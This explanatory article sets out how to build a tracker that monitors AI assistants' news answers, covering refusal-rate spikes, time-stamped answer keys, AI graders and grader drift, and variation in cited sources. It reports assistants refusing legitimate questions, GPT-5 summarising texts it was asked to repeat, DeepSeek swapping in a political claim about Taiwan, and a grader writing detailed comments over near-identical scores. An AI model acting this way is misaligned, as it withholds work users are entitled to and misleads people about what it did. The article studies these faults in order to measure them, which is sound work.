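Finally, the researchers approximated ChatGPT by combining a GPT model with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks text for violence, sexual content and similar material. They counted a page as refused if either one rejected it. They used GPT-4.1 for July and GPT-5 from August, so the "ChatGPT" line covers two different models. The approximation also leaves out the app's system prompt, search and memory. Given the differences that Wang and colleagues found, the approximation needs checking against the app.

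Overall refusal rates were low, as one would expect for encyclopedia articles. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. These figures exclude answers in which a model only appeared to comply. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, for example, it instead stated that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a summary or left out passages, so its rate may be low partly because it declined in other ways.

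### The rises on Israel and abortion

AI Watchman recorded two sudden rises in refusal rates in 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the war in Gaza and ceasefire talks were in the news. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, as Texas legislators debated and passed a bill against abortion medication. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion pages reached 30% at about the same time as GPT-5's rise.

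These percentages are based on few pages. GPT-5's rise came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The system asked for each page only once per round, so chance could have played a part. To check, the researchers sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and in the other 12 attempts it avoided repeating the page without openly refusing. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included for comparison. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before.

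Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion pages probably did increase. The extra runs show that GPT-4.1 consistently refused some of these pages in September, but not how large the increase was, because the researchers had not run the same pages 100 times in August. They also did not use extra runs to test the rises in GPT-5 or on Israel.

Even if both rises were real, their timing would not show that politics caused them. AI Watchman follows 52 categories for each of several models, which gives more than 200 trend lines. Some will jump by chance, and Israel and abortion are in the news so often that a jump on either subject will usually coincide with some event. The dates are also imprecise, because the system labels answers with the date their batch finished, and a round took about ten days. Some answers may therefore be older than the news that seems to explain them.

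OpenAI could also have updated a model or adjusted a filter for unrelated reasons, and length was still the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. The Israel rise did not appear in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model, but a fault or update affecting only GPT-4.1 would produce the same pattern. Repeated answers from before and after the rise, together with steady results on similar topics, would establish that the model's treatment of the subject had changed. Explaining the change would probably require evidence from inside the company.

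### What to store with each answer

The table shows a possible record for the outdated answer in the ferry example, where ChatGPT gave nine deaths instead of eleven.

| What to store | Invented example | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, language and question number | Shows whether two rounds are comparable |
| Full text | The whole answer, with any notes or banners | Allows new grading later |
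| Time | Sent 5 August, 09:14:07 UTC; finished 09:14:31 | Shows what was known at that moment |
| Version label | ChatGPT app, paid plan, model name in the menu | Helps to find changes of model |
| Settings | Search on, memory off, new chat, account 3, London | Helps to rule out changes in the test |
| Links | Addresses of the two cited pages, in order | Shows which sources the assistant used |
| Copies of cited pages | Both pages, saved at 09:15; one, last updated on 4 August at 17:50, gives nine deaths | Preserves pages that publishers may change |
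| Errors | No reply at 09:12; second attempt succeeded | Separates refusals from technical faults |

In this example, the saved page strongly suggests that ChatGPT repeated an early report. If both saved pages had given eleven deaths, a misreading would be more likely. A link alone would not help, because the publisher might have updated the page by the time someone checked it. The tracker should save cited pages within minutes and keep the copies private if it isn't allowed to republish them.

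When querying the endpoint, the tracker should store the model name it requested, the model name returned, the system prompt, and the raw response. For answers collected in the app, a screenshot is a useful addition to the text. Pu and colleagues had to select the whole answer by hand because ChatGPT's copy button exported only GPT-5.4's final answer and left out a short introduction that users could see above it.

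The tracker should never overwrite the original files. Grades, shortened versions and cleaned-up text belong in separate files, labeled with the date and the version of the grading program. If the tracker later improves its list of refusal phrases, it can apply the new list to every old answer, so a change in the list will not look like a change in the assistant. It should also keep both attempts when it retries a question.

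### Schedule, cost and legal protection

The shorter the changes a tracker needs to catch, the more often it should ask. A monthly tracker would probably have missed the rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals, which lasted about a week. To compare assistants fairly, the tracker should ask them at the same time, because a news story can change within an hour. Wang and colleagues' program waited until every app and endpoint was ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds. If an assistant is unavailable, the tracker should retry for a fixed period and, if that fails, record the answer as missing, because an answer collected the next day would reflect later news.

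In 2025, one AI Watchman round cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly rounds would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Running every query twenty times would raise that to about $224,000 to $286,000. News questions are much shorter than Wikipedia pages, but when search is on, the model also has to process the pages it finds. A cheaper approach is to repeat every question a few times, then add many more repeats for questions where a change appears and for some unaffected questions as a comparison.

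AI Watchman saved money by sending requests to OpenAI in batches and to DeepSeek during its discounted hours. This works for frozen encyclopedia pages but is a poor choice for breaking news, where the tester needs to know exactly when the assistant answered. Collecting answers from the apps requires subscriptions and, above all, staff time.

Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage research that automates their apps, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbor for auditing, monitoring and studies of users, which would protect researchers from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. They also want universities to be ready to defend their researchers. A workable law would have to define who qualifies, how much traffic they may send and how they must protect personal data. The proposal alone does not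 permit researchers to ignore a provider's terms. Wang and colleagues advise users of their published collection tool to limit their request rate, follow the applicable terms and laws, and avoid sensitive data.

Pu and colleagues propose that regulators require companies with health assistants to offer researchers an endpoint that reproduces the consumer product. A similar rule for news would make large samples affordable and remove much of the need to automate the apps. Researchers would still have to compare some answers with the app's, because Kirgis and colleagues found that the endpoints OpenAI offered for testing ChatGPT's models did not match the app in the conversations they studied.

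## Grading answers while the facts are still changing

During a news story, the correct answer to a question may change several times in a day. If the answer key holds only the latest figure, a grader will mark a morning answer wrong even if it was correct when given, so the key has to record when each fact was true.

### A time-stamped answer key

In an invented example, gas explodes in a market hall at 08:40 on 12 October 2026, and a tracker sends several assistants the question "How many people died?" The tracker's answer key for that question has four entries.

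| Deaths | Source | Holds from | Lapses at | Why it lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not established | Fire service confirms deaths, gives no number | 09:05 | 09:30 | First count published |
| 3 | Fire service briefing | 09:30 | 11:15 | Count rose |
| 5 | Police statement | 11:15 | 17:00 | Corrected: two hospitals had counted the same person |
| 4 | Police correction | 17:00 | still holds | |

Each time is when the source published the figure, not when people died. Four people had died by noon, but no reliable source had established that, and the best available figure was five. "Not established" is also an entry because it was the correct answer for 25 minutes.

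The reason each figure was dropped affects how answers are graded. The count of three was incomplete, so "at least three" was still true at noon, but the count of five was a mistake, so "at least five" was never true.

Each entry also needs a saved copy of its source and the time the tracker added it. Trackers often learn of a correction late, and without that time nobody can explain why an answer that passed on Monday failed on Friday. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced 86% of the annotation errors in their test questions to facts or evidence pages that had changed. They reported these errors separately from the models' own failures, which is good practice for a tracker too.

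Before the event, the people running the tracker should decide whose statements can open an entry, for example an emergency service, a hospital or two news organisations reporting independently. They should also set a grace period, perhaps 15 minutes after each change, during which both the old and the new figure pass. If the police report five deaths and a hospital reports four, both entries can stay open, and an answer passes if it gives either figure with its source.

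### Two grades for the same answer

As-of grading compares an answer with the answer key entry that was current when the assistant gave it, while final grading compares it with the last entry in the key. The two methods often produce different grades.

| Time | Answer | As-of grade | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Three people have died | Right | Wrong |
| 12:00 | Five people have died | Right | Wrong |
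| 12:00 | Three people have died | Wrong, outdated | Wrong |
| 12:00 | Four people have died | Wrong, unsupported | Right |
| 18:00 | Five people have died | Wrong, outdated | Wrong |
| 18:00 | Four people have died | Right | Right |

A trend line should use the as-of grade, because that grade depends on what the assistant could have found at the time. If it used final grades, a month with many corrected casualty counts would look like a decline in every assistant.

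The final grade instead helps estimate how many users came away with a false belief. Someone who asked at noon and never asked again still thinks five people died, although the assistant reported the police figure accurately. When a story has high as-of scores and low final scores, the errors probably came from the early reports. The final grade also needs a date, since an inquest may change the record a year later.

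A person should review the noon answer of four. The assistant may have guessed, or it may have found a hospital statement that the tracker missed. If the cited page supports the figure and the hospital qualifies as a source, the answer key was incomplete, and the tracker should add the entry and regrade every answer from that period.

### Separate marks for separate faults

A single grade of right or wrong does not show what needs fixing. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) has a numbered list of errors that a tracker can adapt. It was written for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, after 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The table groups some of the toolkit's categories under five marks and adds an invented failing answer for each mark, given at noon.

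| Mark | Question for the grader | Toolkit categories | Failing answer at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the facts match the key at that time? | 1.1 fabricated facts; 1.4 chronology; 1.6 scope | Nine people have died |
| Outdated information | Does the answer present a lapsed fact as current? | 1.3 out-of-date information; 6.5 out-of-date sources | Three people have died |
| Sourcing | Do the cited pages support the main claims? | 6.2 unsourced claims; 6.9 source does not support claim | Five people have died (the cited page gives three) |
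| Stated uncertainty | Does the answer sound as sure as the evidence allows? | 7.6 over-confident tone | The final death toll is five |
| Declining | Did the assistant withhold an answer it could have given? | 7.2 refusal of legitimate questions | I can't discuss ongoing incidents |

An answer can fail on several criteria at once, and an outdated answer usually fails on accuracy too. Grading each criterion separately helps to explain what went wrong. In one of the toolkit's examples, from May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. In another, Copilot said NATO had 30 members because it faithfully repeated an article from 2023, before Sweden joined.

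The broadcasters' evaluators already used a form of as-of grading. A BBC evaluator failed an answer about bird flu because the places it named were not under orders to keep birds indoors "on date of generating the answer".

The toolkit asks assistants to convey as much certainty as a statement deserves, but it has no category for needless doubt. A tracker should add one and, if an AI model helps write the rubric, check that the rubric still covers uncertainty. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had a model list the kinds of information in 56 humanitarian reports on a cyclone and grouped the results into 15 categories. The model used inconsistent names for the hedging of unconfirmed figures, so it was split among several small groups, and none of the final categories covers it.

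Questions that an assistant declines to answer have to be counted in the total. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. After an update, it gets 60 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 35. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rises from 78% to 92%, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

### When "this is not yet confirmed" is the best answer

At 09:15 on the day of the explosion, the best answer is that the fire service has confirmed deaths but has not given a number. At noon the same answer is evasive, because the police published a count at 11:15. A better answer is that police report five deaths and that the count may change.

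The right degree of doubt can differ between two questions about the same event. If the police had given no cause for an explosion by noon, "the police have not said what caused the explosion" would be a correct reply to a question about the cause, but "the number of deaths is not confirmed" would be a poor reply to a question about the death count. The answer key therefore needs separate entries for the cause and the death count.

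A useful statement of uncertainty gives the user what is known and identifies what is unconfirmed. "Details are still emerging" does neither. An assistant could also attach the same warning to every answer, so the tracker should compare how often the assistant hedges on open questions and on settled ones. If it hedges on 80% of open questions and 75% of settled ones, its warnings barely help users tell the two apart.

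Outright refusals are easier to judge. The toolkit describes how Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, was off-limits. The case was one of the biggest stories in Norway, so the assistant was withholding facts that any newspaper reader could find. But some details should be withheld. In another Norwegian case, ChatGPT named a young victim whom the country's media had generally not identified. The key should list such details so that graders do not penalise an assistant for leaving them out.

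### Journalists and AI models as graders

Journalists notice differences in meaning that a quick comparison would miss. An evaluator at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as lacking "experience" when the word in the source was "preparation". But grading 10,000 answers a week at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Most trackers of that size will need an AI model to grade everything and journalists to check a sample.

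The usual way to judge an AI grader is to measure how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both, but it can be high by chance. If 90% of answers are correct, two graders who each pass 90% at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an example from the retailer Target in *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers judged whether product recommendations were poor. They agreed on 85.3% of the pairs, but chance would have produced about 71% agreement, so kappa was only 0.49. The AI grader agreed with each reviewer about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

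Whether a grader passes can depend on the statistic used to measure agreement. Kumar had planned to accept an AI grader if its agreement on 100 items was at least 0.7, but hadn't specified how to measure agreement. All four models passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa, with 0.80. A tracker should publish both figures for each of the five marks and set the pass level beforehand.

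Agreement between people is a reference point for judging an AI grader. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best AI grader reached a kappa of 0.75 on one set of comparisons where people reached 0.92, so it had room to improve. On another set, it reached 0.62 and people reached only 0.56. When people agree that poorly, the rubric may need clearer rules before anyone looks for a better model.

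A grader also needs testing on the kind of answers it will grade. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compares an AI grader with an expert in law, where answers also go out of date, and reports an overall kappa of 0.75 on 192 answers. Kappa was 0.73 to 0.81 for answers that models wrote from supplied legal texts, but 0.59 to 0.64 for answers written with web search or from memory. A news tracker mostly grades answers written with web search, so an agreement figure from supplied documents may be too high.

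Grading can show high agreement and still miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates a grader's stability, which is its ability to ignore edits that should not matter, from its sensitivity, which is its ability to respond to edits that should. Graders that were good at ignoring irrelevant edits scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for sensitivity. A tracker can test sensitivity by changing "five" to "six" or deleting "according to police" in answers that pass, then counting how often the relevant mark changes.

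Asking the same model for several votes does little to fix its mistakes, because it tends to repeat them. Yang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. The money is better spent on having a second journalist grade the sample. The two journalists should grade independently, without knowing which assistant gave each answer, and a third can settle disagreements.

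### What the grader needs to see

An AI grader also has a knowledge cutoff, so its training data may not cover last night's explosion. Giving it evidence marked with its date makes a large difference. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. With summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best system scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without them. Because PolitiFact was the source of both the summaries and the ratings, the test was close to grading with an answer key, which is what a tracker needs, and was not independent fact-checking.

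A model given an answer key may still grade by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in several keys with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade against the altered keys. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement was random and from 98% to 90% when it was plausible. It often rejected answers that matched the altered key. A more forceful instruction reduced the larger drop from 33 percentage points to 22. GPT-5 lost at most about 3 points in any test.

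The effect was smaller for fast-changing facts, probably because models have weaker beliefs about them. Casualty counts from a new event are therefore fairly safe to grade. The risk is greater for a long-standing fact that has just changed, such as who leads a country. Newer graders should be tested on such cases before they are used in a tracker.

The opposite problem occurs when the answer key is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI graders whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave the graders both documents and, in some runs, a record of replacements with half the entries missing. Of 24 outdated citations missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone but one when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

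When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models again caught most of what they had begun to miss, but they also raised false alarms again. The experiment was about standards rather than news, but a tracker's answer key will have similar gaps on a busy day. Journalists should grade part of each round using only the saved sources, to find entries missing from the key.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether a grader takes dates into account by showing it the same answer with two dates, one before the cited standard was replaced and one after. In the market hall example, "five people have died" should pass at noon and fail at 18:00. A grader that fails it both times is either judging the noon answer by later facts or misinterpreting the dates.

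For each answer, the grader should therefore receive:

- the question and the full answer, without the assistant's name;
- the exact time of the answer;
- the key entries up to that time, including those that had already lapsed;
- the saved text of the cited pages.

Later entries belong only in the separate run that produces the final grade. The times should be plain clock times rather than labels such as "recent", because *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI graders favoured answers labelled as recent and rarely mentioned the label in their explanations. The graders in that test chose between two answers, so grading each answer alone may also reduce this bias.

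### When the grader changes

An AI grader is a model, and its provider can update or withdraw it. If a new version grades more strictly, every assistant will seem to get worse at once. Newer versions are not always stricter, though. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 stored proposals and by 0.73 on a larger set, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3.

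Mistral Small 3.2 had a worse fault. It gave 93% of the proposals in the larger set the same score but wrote specific comments on each, so someone who read only the comments would have thought the grader was working.

Changing a grader's prompt can have the same effect as changing its model. Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a grading prompt that they had adjusted for OpenAI's o3. Its ability to tell good recommendations from poor ones fell from 0.84 to 0.53, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A tracker should store the grader's exact name, prompt and raw reply with every grade. Yang and colleagues could not interpret one of their experiments because they had not saved the replies, and their program had silently filled in a verdict whenever it could not read the grader's.

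### A stored set of answers regraded every round

To check whether the AI's grading has changed, researchers can have it regrade a fixed set of old, journalist-graded answers in every round, using the same answer keys and saved pages. Since this material stays the same, any shift in grades beyond the grader's ordinary variation comes from the grader, its prompt or the program around it.

Suppose a tracker stores 200 answers, and its AI grader passes 150 of them in June. When it regrades the same answers in July, it fails 14 that it had passed and passes 2 that it had failed, for a total of 138. The pass rate falls from 75% to 69% without any change in the assistants. If the published accuracy score also fell by six percentage points in July, the tracker has no good evidence that the assistants got worse.

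*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on simulated streams of answers and summaries, switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The system regraded one of 200 stored, human-scored items after every five new ones. It detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 stored items and one regrade for every 20 new ones, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs for each type of text.

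A stored set that is too small can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a much stricter grader, the system with 50 stored items wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs using assistants' answers. A news tracker can partly avoid this problem by regrading the whole stored set before publishing each round.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Li found that a common statistical test, repeated after every new regrade at the usual 5% level, raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1. For each regraded answer, the program compares the gap between the AI's score and the human score with the average gap at the start. It multiplies the total by more than 1 if the difference suggests a stricter grader and by less than 1 if it suggests a more lenient one. A second total does the reverse,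 so it grows when the differences suggest a more lenient grader.

If the grader has not changed, the chance that one such total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often someone checks it. Li tracked five kinds of score in two directions, which made ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%. Of 60 unchanged streams, 2 produced a false alarm.

Before replacing a grader, the tracker should run the old and new versions side by side on the stored answers. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls and a different response to each kind of fault:

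- If the new grader can no longer separate good answers from bad ones, do not use it.
- If it ranks the answers differently, regrade the old answers or keep the old grader.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, adjust the scores.

For a news tracker, regrading is usually the better choice even in the last case. Adjusting the average doesn't show which answers deserve a different grade, and a simple formula fitted to the whole larger set explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The tracker should regrade its whole archive with the new model, using the original keys and cut-off times, and publish the old and new series together for at least one round. It must do this while the old grader is still available, because a provider may withdraw it with little notice.

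The stored set needs plenty of wrong, outdated and evasive answers. If 95% of its answers are correct, a grader that passes everything would score 95%. The set also needs to be updated occasionally as the stories and the style of answers change. The tracker can replace part of it at a time and have journalists grade the new items before adding them. Using an open-weight model as the grader offers further protection, because the tracker can download and keep a copy that no provider can change. A grader that never changes can still be consistently wrong, so it needs the same tests against journalists' grades.

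## Measuring ordinary variation in answers and sources

Even with a reliable grader, the score of an unchanged assistant goes up and down. Suppose a tracker asks an assistant the same 100 questions every week. The assistant always answers 84 correctly, always gets 4 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 12 right. Its long-run average is 90%, but it could easily score 88% one week and 92% the next. A tracker has to measure these swings before it can treat a fall as drift. The links an assistant cites need the same check, because they often change even when the answer does not.

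### Why identical questions get different answers

The first cause is random sampling, and the temperature setting controls how much it varies the answers. The model scores each possible next piece of text, and at temperature *T* a piece with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). Suppose that "eleven" and "nine" are the only plausible death tolls in the ferry example, and "eleven" scores one point higher. The assistant then answers "eleven" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. Some endpoints return log probabilities, which researchers can use to work out these percentages without asking the question hundreds of times.

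At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring piece of text, but answers can still differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) attributes this to rounding in the hardware's calculations and to servers that process several requests together. When two pieces have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the software picks. Providers can also change how their servers group requests, or how precisely they calculate, without renaming the model, and such a change counts as drift if it lasts.

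Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, measured how often answers change. They put 209 yes-or-no questions to five AI search systems, then asked again after five minutes and after 24 hours. They set the temperature to zero on the systems that allowed it. Within five minutes, 9% to 27% of the answers had changed between yes, no and mixed, depending on the system. After 24 hours, the range was nearly the same, at 10% to 28%. In one case, Google's AI Overviews correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later said that it does.

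These rates are probably higher than they would be in news tracking, because the researchers chose questions for which another model assigned about equal probabilities to yes and no. Lowering the temperature helped only sometimes. It cut the five-minute rate from 18% to 9% for GPT-4o with optional search, but the rate for Perplexity's Sonar was 27% at either setting.

Search adds more variation. An assistant may search on one attempt and answer from memory on the next, and when it searches, it usually writes its own queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions to a small ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 nano, through its endpoint. The model wrote about four search queries for each question, with new ones every time. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. The searches returned 26 pages on average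 and the model cited three, so it had many others to choose from. In the ferry example, one search might find the coastguard's latest statement and another might find an early newspaper report.

The search index can change between two repeats of a question, especially during a major news story. Sending the repeats within a few minutes of each other keeps this effect small and gives the cleanest measure of ordinary variation.

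The main cause of variation seems to depend on the product. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked Reddit's AI search feature 10,000 advice questions three times each and traced most of the differences to retrieval. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, found that the retrieval outsiders can observe explained less of the variation in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked for lists, such as the best board games, and scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1. Pairs of ChatGPT answers scored 0.73 on average. Pairs with the same search query and the same cited sites scored 0.82, which still leaves a good deal of variation. Some of the remaining variation may come from pages that ChatGPT read but did not cite. A tracker can measure ordinary variation without separating these causes, because repeating the question captures their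 combined effect.

### Jaccard overlap

Jaccard overlap is the usual measure of how far two sets of links agree. It divides the number of links that two answers share by the number of different links they cite together. If two answers cite five links each and share three, they cite seven different links (5 + 5 − 3), so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Pu and colleagues used this measure to compare ChatGPT's app with its endpoint.

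| Shared links, out of five in each answer | Different links in total | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

The overlap falls quickly as links change, so it is easy to misread. When both answers cite the same number of links, the share that stays is 2*J* / (1 + *J*), where *J* is the overlap. An overlap of 0.35 therefore means that about half of the links (52%) stay. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) incorrectly interprets it to mean that 65% of the links have changed.

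Anyone tracking sources also has to decide when two links count as the same. Two BBC articles are different pages on the same site, so overlap is higher when links are compared by site rather than by page. Tracking codes at the end of an address can make one page look like two. Pairs in which neither answer has links also need a rule. Schulte and colleagues leave them out, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues give them a perfect score. Changing the rule halfway through a series could by itself make overlap jump.

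### How quickly cited sources change

Kirsten and colleagues ran several thousand searches in July and August 2025 and repeated them about two months later. Links that appeared both times made up 18% of all the distinct links in Google's AI Overviews, compared with 45% in Google's ordinary results. If the lists were the same length both times, about 31% of the links stayed in AI Overviews and 62% stayed in the ordinary results. The range of topics that the answers covered remained largely stable. A change in sources is therefore weak evidence of a change in content, and a tracker should report the two separately. Topic coverage is a coarse measure, though, because an answer that changed a death toll from nine to eleven would still cover the same topics.

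The two months may not account for all of the turnover in AI Overviews. The researchers did not report how much the links overlapped between two searches on the same day. If that overlap was already low, much of the turnover was ordinary variation.

Schulte and colleagues made this comparison for ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. From January to March 2026, they asked 32 questions a day about phone plans, running shoes, laptops and selling a house. The average overlap in sources from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. They then asked each question up to ten times in succession, and the overlap between answers given within 24 hours of each other was almost the same, at 0.32 to 0.43. The daily overlap would have been clearly lower if the sources had drifted much overnight, so much of the apparent daily drift was ordinary variation.

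The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable because the daily comparison scored a pair of answers zero when only one had links, while the 24-hour comparison left out answers without links. This difference lowers the daily figure, so it would exaggerate overnight drift. Each assistant also needs its own baseline, because average overlap within 24 hours was 0.23 for ChatGPT and 0.51 for Gemini.

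Drift too slow to notice overnight can still build up over weeks. Chen and Koudas collected answers every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026 and divided the 90 days into two-week periods. They counted how often the assistants cited each page, rather than comparing pairs of answers, and measured how much of the difference between pages on the same website persisted. Within a period, 63% to 67% of this difference was repeatable. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of it for ChatGPT and 47% for Gemini, while periods ten weeks apart shared 14% and 29%. Perplexity's figure fell to zero, but it cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so there was little to measure.

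These results are consistent because two answers on the same day cite different pages largely by chance, while the set of pages an assistant tends to cite changes over weeks. The table lists the direct measurements of link overlap.

| Study | Questions | Time between answers | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | Commercial: US home internet | Same day | 0.15 (ChatGPT) |
| Schulte and colleagues | Commercial: four Swiss markets | Within 24 hours | 0.32–0.43 |
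| Schulte and colleagues | Commercial: four Swiss markets | One day | 0.34–0.42 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Mixed: general, political, science, shopping | About two months | 0.18 (AI Overviews); 0.45 (ordinary Google results) |

None of these samples consisted of news questions, though Kirsten and colleagues included political questions, some about recent executive orders. They also collected 100 trending searches, such as "emmy winners 2025", but left these out of the two-month comparison. Sources probably change faster for news, because publishers keep adding articles about the same event, but these studies do not show how much faster.

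A news tracker therefore has to measure its own baseline. In every round, it can ask each question several times within a few minutes, calculate the overlap between those answers, and compare it with the overlap between answers from different rounds. If the overlap within a round is 0.35, an overlap of 0.33 between rounds shows little sign of drift, but if it falls to 0.20, the assistant is probably drawing on different sources.

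The uncertainty of such a comparison depends on the number of questions and answers, not the number of pairs. Ten answers to one question make 45 pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the ten answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues therefore average the pairs for each question first and treat the question as the unit of analysis.

Tracking outlets instead of individual pages has the same problem. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's search product. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of about 5.5% to 12.5%. Runner's World received about 6%, with an interval of about 4% to 8%. Two hundred answers were not enough to establish which site the product cited more. A tracker that ranks news outlets after one round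 of that size would face the same uncertainty.

### How many questions and repeats a tracker needs

The number of answers a tracker needs depends on whether it is measuring an assistant's accuracy or checking whether that accuracy has changed. In the earlier example, the assistant always answers 84 questions correctly, always gets 4 wrong and has an even chance on the other 12. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the variation in its scores has two parts.

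The variance between questions, 0.06 here, measures how much their chances of a correct answer differ. The variance within questions comes from the assistant giving different answers to the same question. For a question with chance *p* of a correct answer, it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for each of the 12 uncertain questions and zero for the others. The average over all 100 questions is 0.03.

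If a tracker asks *n* questions *k* times each, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

standard error of a level = √((0.06 + 0.03/*k*) / *n*)

Asking 100 questions once each gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Asking each question 20 times adds 1,900 answers but lowers the error only to 2.5 points, because most of it comes from which 100 questions happened to be chosen.

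Repeats help much more when the tracker measures a change on the same fixed panel. Each question is then compared with itself, as in a paired test, so the differences between questions cancel out:

standard error of a change = √(2 × 0.03 / (*n* × *k*))

The 2 accounts for chance errors in both rounds. With 100 questions, 20 repeats reduce the error from 2.4 percentage points to 0.55. The table gives the errors for other designs, also in percentage points.

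| Questions × repeats | Answers per round | Level | Change, same questions | Change, new questions each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 × 20 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Only the total number of answers matters for measuring change on the same panel of questions. To measure a level, or to compare rounds with different questions, it is much better to ask more questions than to repeat the same ones. But someone has to write and check each new question and keep its answer key up to date, while a repeat only has to be run and graded.

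A tracker using the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a change 2.8 times its standard error. On the 100-question panel, that is a change of about 7 points with one answer per question, 3 points with five and 1.5 points with 20. Five answers per question could be enough for many trackers, and would cut the weekly programme's total from 520,000 answers a year with 20 per question to 130,000.

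These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The questions are a random sample of those the score is meant to represent, and their results are independent. Ten questions about one explosion may all fail because of the same bad article, in which case they count for little more than one.
- The repeats are independent. If the provider stores an answer and sends it again, 20 repeats may contain only one real attempt. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues rarely saw exact repeats in the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, but a tracker should check.
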